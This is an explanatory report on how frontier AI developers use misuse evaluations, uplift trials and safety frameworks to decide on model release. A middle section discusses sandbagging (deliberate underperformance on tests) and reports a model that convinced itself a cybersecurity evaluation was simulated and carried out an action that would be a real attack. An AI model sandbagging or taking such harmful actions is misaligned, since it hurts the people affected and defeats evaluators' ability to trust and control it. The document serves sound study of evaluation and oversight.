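# How test results on misuse decide whether a frontier AI model is released

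## What is being decided when a company tests a model for misuse?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. The companies that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) used much the same definition. The skills that make such a model useful can also make it dangerous. A model that finds security flaws for a program's maintainers can find the same flaws for an attacker, and a model that helps a biologist rescue a failed experiment might help someone trying to make a weapon.

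Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm. Developers test for it before they deploy a model, or make it available for use. The company then decides who gets the model and under what protections. Most large developers have described in advance how they plan to decide. They do this in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions. They report the tests and safeguards in a system card, the document that accompanies a release.

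### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Misuse testing includes capability evaluations and safeguard tests, which are easy to confuse. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do when testers try to bring out its full ability. A safeguard test measures whether the model's safeguards stop someone trying to get past them. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring, account checks and limits on access.

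Both kinds of test start from a threat model, a description of who might cause which harm, by what steps, and where the model would help. Testers ultimately want to know the uplift, which is how much better a person does at the harmful task with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine and a textbook.

In a capability evaluation, testers remove the model's safeguards as far as they can. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its strongest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a long task). If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), testers should also retrain the model as an attacker could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability,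 because outsiders may later find better ways to draw that ability out.

A safeguard test restores a model's protections and attacks them. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. OpenAI's staff gather the results into a separate report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well that safeguard works, and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that when a red team finds no flaws, this doesn't show that the risk is low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss them.

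A release decision needs both a capability evaluation and a test of the finished product. If testers try only the finished product and it refuses every dangerous request, they cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking it. That difference matters a great deal once someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. A capability evaluation alone is also inadequate, because it measures the model without its safeguards, a version the public may never use. A very capable model with strong safeguards can pose less risk than a moderately capable one with none.

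Developers therefore tend to take the two in order. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two thresholds applied in sequence. A model crosses the first, the capability threshold, if it has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released with no extra safeguards. The company moves on to the second, whether deployment is acceptable with safeguards added, only if the model has crossed the first. Under Amazon's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), both sets of results go to the launch review, and senior leaders read the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision".

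### Decline, defer, or accept with safeguards

When a model scores well below every threshold, the decision is fairly easy, and the company can release it with ordinary protections. The decision is harder when the tests find a dangerous ability or cannot rule one out. The company then has three options.

The company can decline the deployment, defer it until stated conditions are met, or accept it with stated safeguards. It might defer, for example, until the filters survive another round of attacks or an outside laboratory finishes its own tests.

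The South Korean company Naver's policy illustrates all three. According to Bengio and colleagues, Naver deploys low-risk systems and monitors them afterwards. When it has identified a risk, it either limits the system to authorised users or withholds it until it has added safety measures, depending on the use. It does not deploy high-risk systems.

A deferral differs from a refusal because it has conditions for reopening the decision. A company that says "not yet" without saying what it is waiting for tells its staff and customers very little, and it can easily change its mind when a competitor launches something. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of model weights, recommends that a release memorandum define what would reopen the decision. Doing the same seems worthwhile for every other kind of deployment.

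A company can accept the risk of releasing a model without finding the model harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies accepted a remaining risk that they could not measure precisely.

In practice a developer often revisits its decision, and may move from "defer" to "accept" or withdraw an earlier acceptance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that established risk-management standards call for, in which the developer assesses the risk, adds protections, then assesses again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer adds more protections, halts the deployment, or recalls a model already released.

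### One model, several decisions

A developer can release a model in several ways, which differ in how much control the developer keeps over it.

| Form of deployment | Who can use the model | What the developer can do if it has misjudged the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff, and AI agents working for them | Restrict or stop the use, often without outsiders knowing that anything happened |
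| Chosen customers | Partners, or users who have passed a check (vetted access) | Watch a small group closely and withdraw access |
| General access | Anyone with an account, through an app or a programming interface | Tighten filters, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Very little |

The last row, open weights, differs from the others because the company and everyone else must live with a mistaken release. A company can correct a mistake about general access within hours or days. Once weights are public, hosting sites can take down the official files, but as Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved. Users can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model, and the developer cannot make them install a fix.

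A company can choose among the three outcomes separately for each row. For example, the developer of a hypothetical model that can break into well-defended computer systems might accept internal use on machines cut off from the internet, accept access for a few dozen security firms it has checked, defer general access until its filters hold up better, and decline open-weight release. All four decisions rest on the same capability evaluation, but they differ in who the users are, which safeguards can work on them, and whether the company can withdraw the model.

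### When the decision falls due

The best-known moment of decision comes just before a public launch, but it is neither the earliest nor the last.

A developer may have to decide whether to continue training a model before it is finished. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, distinguished deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Thieves might steal the model, or it might escape human control during internal use. A company that runs its first serious tests in launch week has already faced the containment risks for months, so developers also test unfinished versions. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems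 and its monitoring.

The next decision is whether to use the model inside the company. Employees can misuse a model too, and an intruder can take over an employee's account; Anthropic counted both among its deployment risks from the start. Companies usually use their newest and strongest systems internally before anyone else sees them. Yet Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external release, and that some researchers suspect many companies have no real procedure for it. Internal deployment is probably the decision with the least public information.

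Before an external release, the company considers the capability and safeguard results together and decides whether to release the model to selected customers, make it generally available, or publish its weights. A system card documents this decision.

A company has to make a new decision when it adds a use or feature to a model that is already running. OpenAI calls for another review when a change means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Its three examples are letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. The model itself may not have changed, but its users can now do more with it. For example, testing a chatbot that can only answer questions provides little evidence about how people could misuse it once it can browse the web and run code.

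Finally, an incident can reopen an earlier decision. A successful attack or a widely shared jailbreak provides a kind of evidence that no pre-release test supplies, and the company has to reconsider whether its earlier acceptance still stands. After a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI halted research work in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume. This was a deferral in the sense used here, applied to the company's own research.

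### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

Developers had none of this in place in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator named GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not publish the full model because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version instead, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right.

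In May 2019 OpenAI turned this refusal into what it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models in order of size, smallest first, with time after each release to see how people used it. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, and shared the larger versions with research partners in the meantime. The order mattered because OpenAI was releasing the models' weights and could not take them back.

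OpenAI had set no threshold, so it had to weigh mixed evidence. Some findings favoured caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low for the detector to be used alone. Other findings favoured release. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI wrote that the small difference made it more inclined to publish. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model also gave OpenAI less and less extra time, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

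MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that some researchers thought the delay in releasing GPT-2 was a sensible precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. In hindsight, GPT-2 was a weak model, so its harmlessness in the following months is little evidence of whether staged release would contain a dangerous one. But the episode raised most of the considerations that developers still argue about, including what a model adds to the tools people already have and how soon someone else will publish an equivalent.

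The first safety frameworks came four years later. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and committed to pausing the training of larger models, or delaying their deployment, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Unlike with GPT-2, the companies now tried to say beforehand which findings would stop them.

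At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly committed to this idea. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Naver and Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measures could keep the risks below the thresholds.

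The promise is strong, but the commitments are voluntary. Although they call for input from governments and other trusted parties, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Nearly two years later, Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

Practice has changed in two main ways since Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, nine of them with conditions for halting a deployment. The law has also begun to incorporate what was voluntary, so OpenAI (2026) now publishes a second framework to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

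## When does a test show that a model can reliably help someone do serious harm?

Companies mostly write their capability thresholds in words, which then have to be turned into tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company released its Claude Opus 4 model, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A test for this threshold has to define how much help is significant. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the leading frameworks in late 2025 and found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests or scores.

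Testers start with a threat model, such as a science graduate with no laboratory experience who wants to grow a known pathogen. They break the attack into steps, such as planning it, getting the materials and doing the laboratory work, and look for the steps where people like this usually fail. They choose a stand-in task for one of those steps, since they can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon. Then they pick a comparison, usually the same kind of person with a search engine, and decide in advance what result would worry them.

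Such a test shows only how much better people with a certain background did on a certain task when they had the model. Concluding that the model could help someone cause mass deaths takes several more inferences. For example, the task may have been one of the easier parts of the attack, or the volunteers may have tried less hard than a real attacker would.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program can score. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks how to fix failed experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A low score on a test like this is informative, because a model that cannot answer troubleshooting questions probably cannot guide a beginner through the work. A high score is harder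 to interpret, because the questions are written by experts who know which details matter. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a beginner may not know what to ask a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots), or notice when its answer is wrong.

Expert red-teaming covers some of what benchmarks miss. Specialists spend long sessions trying to complete part of a harmful project with the model's help, then judge how useful it was. They can follow up on a vague answer and see whether the model spots a flaw in a plan. But the result is the opinion of a few people, usually formed without a comparison group, and another panel might disagree.

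A controlled uplift trial is the only method that measures uplift directly. Researchers assign some people to work with the model and others to work without it, then compare the two groups. These trials are slow and still uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with running one.

Finally, evidence can come from real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and judges the uplift in each by the speed, scale and depth that AI added. Unlike a trial, this evidence involves actual attackers. However, it covers only the misuse that the company detected, and investigators have to guess what the same attacker would have managed without AI. It also arrives after release, so a developer can hardly rely on it for attacks that could kill thousands of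 people.

### What "reliably" means in numbers

If a model gets someone through a task in only 10% of attempts, 20 attempts still give that person about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of failing all 20 times is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 20 attempts | In 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
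| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |

The number of attempts an attacker can make matters as much as the success rate. An attacker trying to break into a computer can often try again within minutes, while a failed laboratory procedure can take weeks and use up scarce materials. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy with a break-in but can be hard with a cell culture.

The table assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If a model gives the same wrong advice every time, twenty attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one. Tasks with more steps are also more likely to fail. Someone with an 80% chance of success at each of five steps will finish all five only about a third of the time.

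The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude from failures. A model with a true success rate of 5% would still fail all 60 runs of a test about 4.6% of the time. So if a model fails all 60, the testers can rule out only success rates above roughly 5%, by the usual 95% standard. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit. An attacker with a 5% success rate and 20 tries would more likely than not succeed at least once. To lower the limit to 1%, testers need about 300 runs without a success, which is feasible for an automated test but not for an eight-week trial with people.

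Evaluators also have to compare the success rate with the model to the rate without it. If someone would succeed in 9% of attempts using a search engine and 10% using the model, their chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts rises only from about 85% to 88%. A workable definition, then, is that a model reliably helps if the person in the threat model, with the time, money and attempts they could realistically have, would probably succeed with the model's help and would be much less likely to succeed without it.

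### Claude Opus 4 and the plan-writing trial

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-known decision to rest partly on an uplift trial. Contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), citing the system card, reported that plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the others.

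That is a large difference in grades, but grades do not measure a plan's chance of working. A plan with two and a half times the marks may still have no chance if one essential step is wrong. The groups were also so small that a few unusually able people could have moved the average.

Besides running the trial, Anthropic had experts red-team Opus 4 and tested it on long virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, and DNA synthesis. The results did not convince the company that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic later explained that, because of them, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds who set out to develop such weapons. It released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the weights, and described the step as precautionary. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed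 under the ordinary level.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Two larger studies with mid-2025 models appeared in February 2026, and at first sight they disagree.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices computer-based problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between using several frontier models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with the models or with only the internet. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks for which the researchers had expert scores. A critique titled *Novice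 Uplift?* points out that the multiplier starts from a very low base. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so even with the models, the novices got most answers wrong.

Hong and colleagues tested whether such help carries over to laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training and a short course on using chatbots but no scientific guidance. The tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. Assessors did not know which group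 each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

The model group did somewhat better on smaller measures. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

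This trial is decent evidence against AI having a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

### Why the trials disagree

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Anthropic graded plans, Zhang and colleagues marked answers, and Hong and colleagues counted physical samples that met a standard. If beginners fail because they struggle to handle cells and equipment, AI might well improve their plans and answers a great deal without changing the number of samples that meet the standard. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits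 that explanation. Biologists call this sort of hands-on skill tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work or watching someone else do it.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND to reanalyze the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at a step in the cloning task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. In the original coding, 56 people in the model group had requested the correct pieces and only 12 of them succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the bottleneck. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used those. Only 29 people went into their final attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21%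 of the original 56.

The 41% is an upper limit, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. Still, it shifts part of the blame from the novices' manual skill to the models' advice, which newer models can improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) points to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. These are good reasons to doubt that a lack of tacit knowledge will always stop an inexperienced person. They do not show how many more people would overcome that lack with a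 chatbot's help, and the one large trial that tried to measure this found little difference with the models of 2025.

Even a clear positive result would not translate directly into deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

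### The developers' trials of 2026

Later trials used more skilled participants. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran expert red-teaming, an uplift trial on writing virology protocols and another on planning a biological catastrophe. The participants were 33 PhD-level biologists, and the comparison was the internet alone. In the virology trial, they averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it.

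A protocol can score well and still contain an error that would make it fail, so the graders also counted these critical failures. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of that part of the system card, gives an average of 4.3 per protocol with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than its successor, which suggests that trials of this size cannot rank similar models precisely. In the catastrophe trial, the graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

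Although no participant had managed the complete task, Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed the lower of its two current biological and chemical thresholds and was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. According to *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the card, this threshold (CB-1) concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons. The model could save even experts substantial time.

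Outside testers now also examine new models, usually without human trials. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability relative to earlier OpenAI models and no distinct jump. SecureBio received access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, which left too little time for a trial like the one in Boston.

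### How a result can mislead

Some errors make a model look weaker than it is. The most common is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers or participants fail to draw out what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices were evidently wasting some of the help. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells is an obvious thing to show the model. More use did not predict more success in that trial, so the remedy is probably better training in how to use the model. But if real attackers are just as clumsy with chatbots, clumsy participants give a more accurate estimate of how much the model helps attackers now, while skilled participants show how much it could help once attackers learn to use it well.

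Other errors inflate a score. When a benchmark leaks, its questions and answers become public and may end up in a model's training data. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants also found questions from two of the benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by using unpublished material. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one OpenAI test in which the model predicts the outcomes of unpublished experiments by seven academics. Relying on unpublished work limits the test to only 21 results.

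A benchmark saturates when models do so well on it that their scores can no longer be used to distinguish between them, or to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 0.221. When a model is already that far above the experts, a higher score from the next model is very little evidence of whether a beginner could do something new with its help.

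A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test as a test. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for example when a model answers questions about pathogens poorly because a good score would bring restrictions. Awareness does not imply sandbagging, but it makes sandbagging possible. It also casts doubt on tests of how a model chooses to behave. If a model might be holding back, a low score cannot support the claim that it lacks the ability.

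In 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its environment was simulated. It had worked out that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if the environment were real, then "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", in Anthropic's words as quoted in a letter from Rep. Casar's office. According to the letter, the earliest incident in this series happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

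The model did more harm because it believed the test was fake, which is the reverse of sandbagging. But this shows that a model's belief about whether it is being tested can change what it does. To check for underperformance, testers can retrain a copy of the model on the task and see whether its score jumps by more than the training could explain, compare the score with those of slightly weaker models, or look for odd patterns such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Each of these checks can catch clumsy sandbagging, but none would prove that a very capable model had done its best. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic judged that the deceptive abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 were not strong enough to invalidate its evidence. The company will have to make that judgement again for every stronger model.

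Finally, the task may be a poor proxy for the harm. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised this question about the tests behind the Opus 4 decision, and *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviewed the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of real risk. The conditions of the laboratory trial could make the harm look either easier or harder than it would be for an attacker. The trial gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. But it also banned them from asking anyone for help, studying at home or continuing past eight weeks. Newer tests are designed to be closer to real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental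 data, because the tidy images chosen for scientific papers may not show how ambiguous ordinary laboratory results are.

### Why "we cannot rule it out" has become the usual trigger

Evidence about a model's capabilities can support three different conclusions. The first is that the model is dangerous. Showing this would take something like a trial in which far more novices completed every step of the process with the model than without it. None of the biological trials described above found that. Danger is easier to demonstrate directly in hacking, because testers can let a model attack a working copy of a system. In 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking.

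To conclude that a model is not dangerous, testers need to see it fail a task that any attacker would have to complete, over many runs and despite their best efforts to get it to succeed. Benchmarks used to provide this evidence fairly easily. When models did much worse than experts on basic questions, a company could reasonably say that they were of little use to a bioweapons project, without having to settle exactly how much help would be too much.

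When testers can show neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe, they can conclude only that they cannot rule the danger out. This conclusion is about the evidence, and it can apply to models ranging from nearly harmless to just short of proven dangerous. A trial that finds no significant difference usually supports only this conclusion, so the Boston trial did not show that the models of 2025 were safe.

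Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by requiring the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If the company could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", upgrade the safeguards and then check whether the next threshold up was in doubt too. The main reason for this approach is that missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe, while unneeded ones annoy customers and block some legitimate biology.

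This situation has become common as models have improved. METR explains that models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks, so those benchmarks can no longer clearly rule out that a model could reliably help someone do serious harm. Trials that could provide better evidence take many weeks, but companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. Four new frontier models came out during the Boston trial.

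It is also becoming harder to rule out that models have reached the next threshold, Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns helping well-resourced teams create novel weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not do this, and rated the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 was also below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For its successor, Mythos 5.1, an independent review by MCNAIR found that most of the case for being below the threshold rested on human-run red-teaming, in which the models had failed to show expert-level ideas, strategic judgement and well-calibrated technical guidance. If the next model shows these abilities, most of that case will no longer hold.

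One objection to the "cannot rule out" rule is that its outcome depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. A company with poor tests may add safeguards to a harmless model, and a company that relies on an easy test may declare a risk ruled out when a harder test would have left it open. The rule also doesn't measure the size of the risk, so when a company cannot rule out the risk for a model or for its successor, the results don't show how much the danger has grown.

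METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies apply to each model in between. Boston's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading benchmark, and people who know how to run such a trial are scarcer than money. But this only works if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. If it has published the model's weights, results that arrive six months later come too late for it to do that.

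## How do companies' published policies turn a finding into a decision?

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that people with a science degree but little laboratory experience are several times more likely to complete the steps for making a known pathogen when they have the model. No biological trial so far has produced such a result. Suppose also that the experts who review the developer's trial agree that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon. The company's next step should follow from its safety framework.

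OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have each published a policy on dangerous abilities in their models. All four companies describe these abilities in words, test how close a model comes to having them, and set out what they will do if it has them. The policies differ on whether finding such an ability restricts only the model's release or also its further development, and on what the safeguards have to achieve.

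### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens up a route to such harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In biology and chemistry, a High model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI measures this assistance, also called uplift, against the tools available in 2021. A Critical model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to laboratory equipment, make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

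OpenAI begins with quick automated tests. For each one, its staff choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a slower study such as a laboratory trial. The group also considers how sound the tests were, so a high score alone doesn't settle the question. The imagined finding fits the High threshold almost word for word, so the group would probably conclude that the model had crossed it.

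OpenAI would then have to protect the model's weights with stronger security during development and add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. It could keep training the model and using it internally.

The group also assesses the safeguards. If it is confident that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it recommends deployment. If it is unsure, it can ask for more tests. If the safeguards fall short, it can recommend stronger ones or different conditions of deployment. OpenAI's list of options doesn't include a permanent refusal, and the company wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The process therefore leans towards deferring or narrowing a deployment rather than refusing it permanently.

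If a model reached the Critical level, meaning it could help an expert create a new kind of pathogen, OpenAI would have to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the firmest rule in any of the four frameworks. But OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the framework in April 2025, so the rule's strength depends on which safeguards and controls the company later decides are enough.

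OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, for hacking. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require before training continues. It does not appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 version since then.

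### Google DeepMind: Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. Each level marks the minimum ability a model without safeguards would need to cause severe harm along a path Google has identified. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

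Expected harm combines the likelihood of an attack with the damage it would do, so a small increase in the chance of a pandemic could count as much as a large increase in the chance of a minor attack. Expected harm is a sensible way to think about risk, but an uplift trial doesn't measure it. To apply the level to the imagined finding, Google's staff would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how many would succeed only because of the model, and how much damage they would do.

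Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google reviews the remaining risk at both tiers but calls for a safety case only at the Critical tier. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Google sets alert thresholds below the Critical level to give itself time to prepare. When a model reaches one, staff estimate how far it is from Critical and draw up a response, which usually means adding safeguards. If they decide the model is far from Critical and the risk is acceptable, they may adjust the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but it means an alert does not commit Google to any particular safeguard.

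If the model has reached the Critical level, Google may release it only after an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. The assessment can cover how well the safeguards work, how widely Google plans to release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can already do. Google considers the safeguards adequate if they reduce the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

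Google requires this review only for external deployment. It may keep training the model and using it internally, as long as it judges the weights secure enough. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. A biological finding therefore doesn't halt development by itself. The wording also doesn't cover a model that would help only well-resourced groups.

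### Meta: thresholds based on outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts from the disasters Meta wants to prevent, because the company expects these to change less than AI models' abilities. For each disaster, Meta describes threat scenarios and tests whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one. The imagined finding fits a scenario in which small groups with low or moderate skill become able to carry out complex biological work. Other scenarios cover skilled groups that produce more dangerous agents or develop new ones.

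OpenAI and Meta both use the risk levels High and Critical, but define them differently. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps novices with known weapons, and Critical if it helps experts with new ones. Meta could rate both models High, because its High level covers any model whose deployment could substantially contribute to any of its scenarios.

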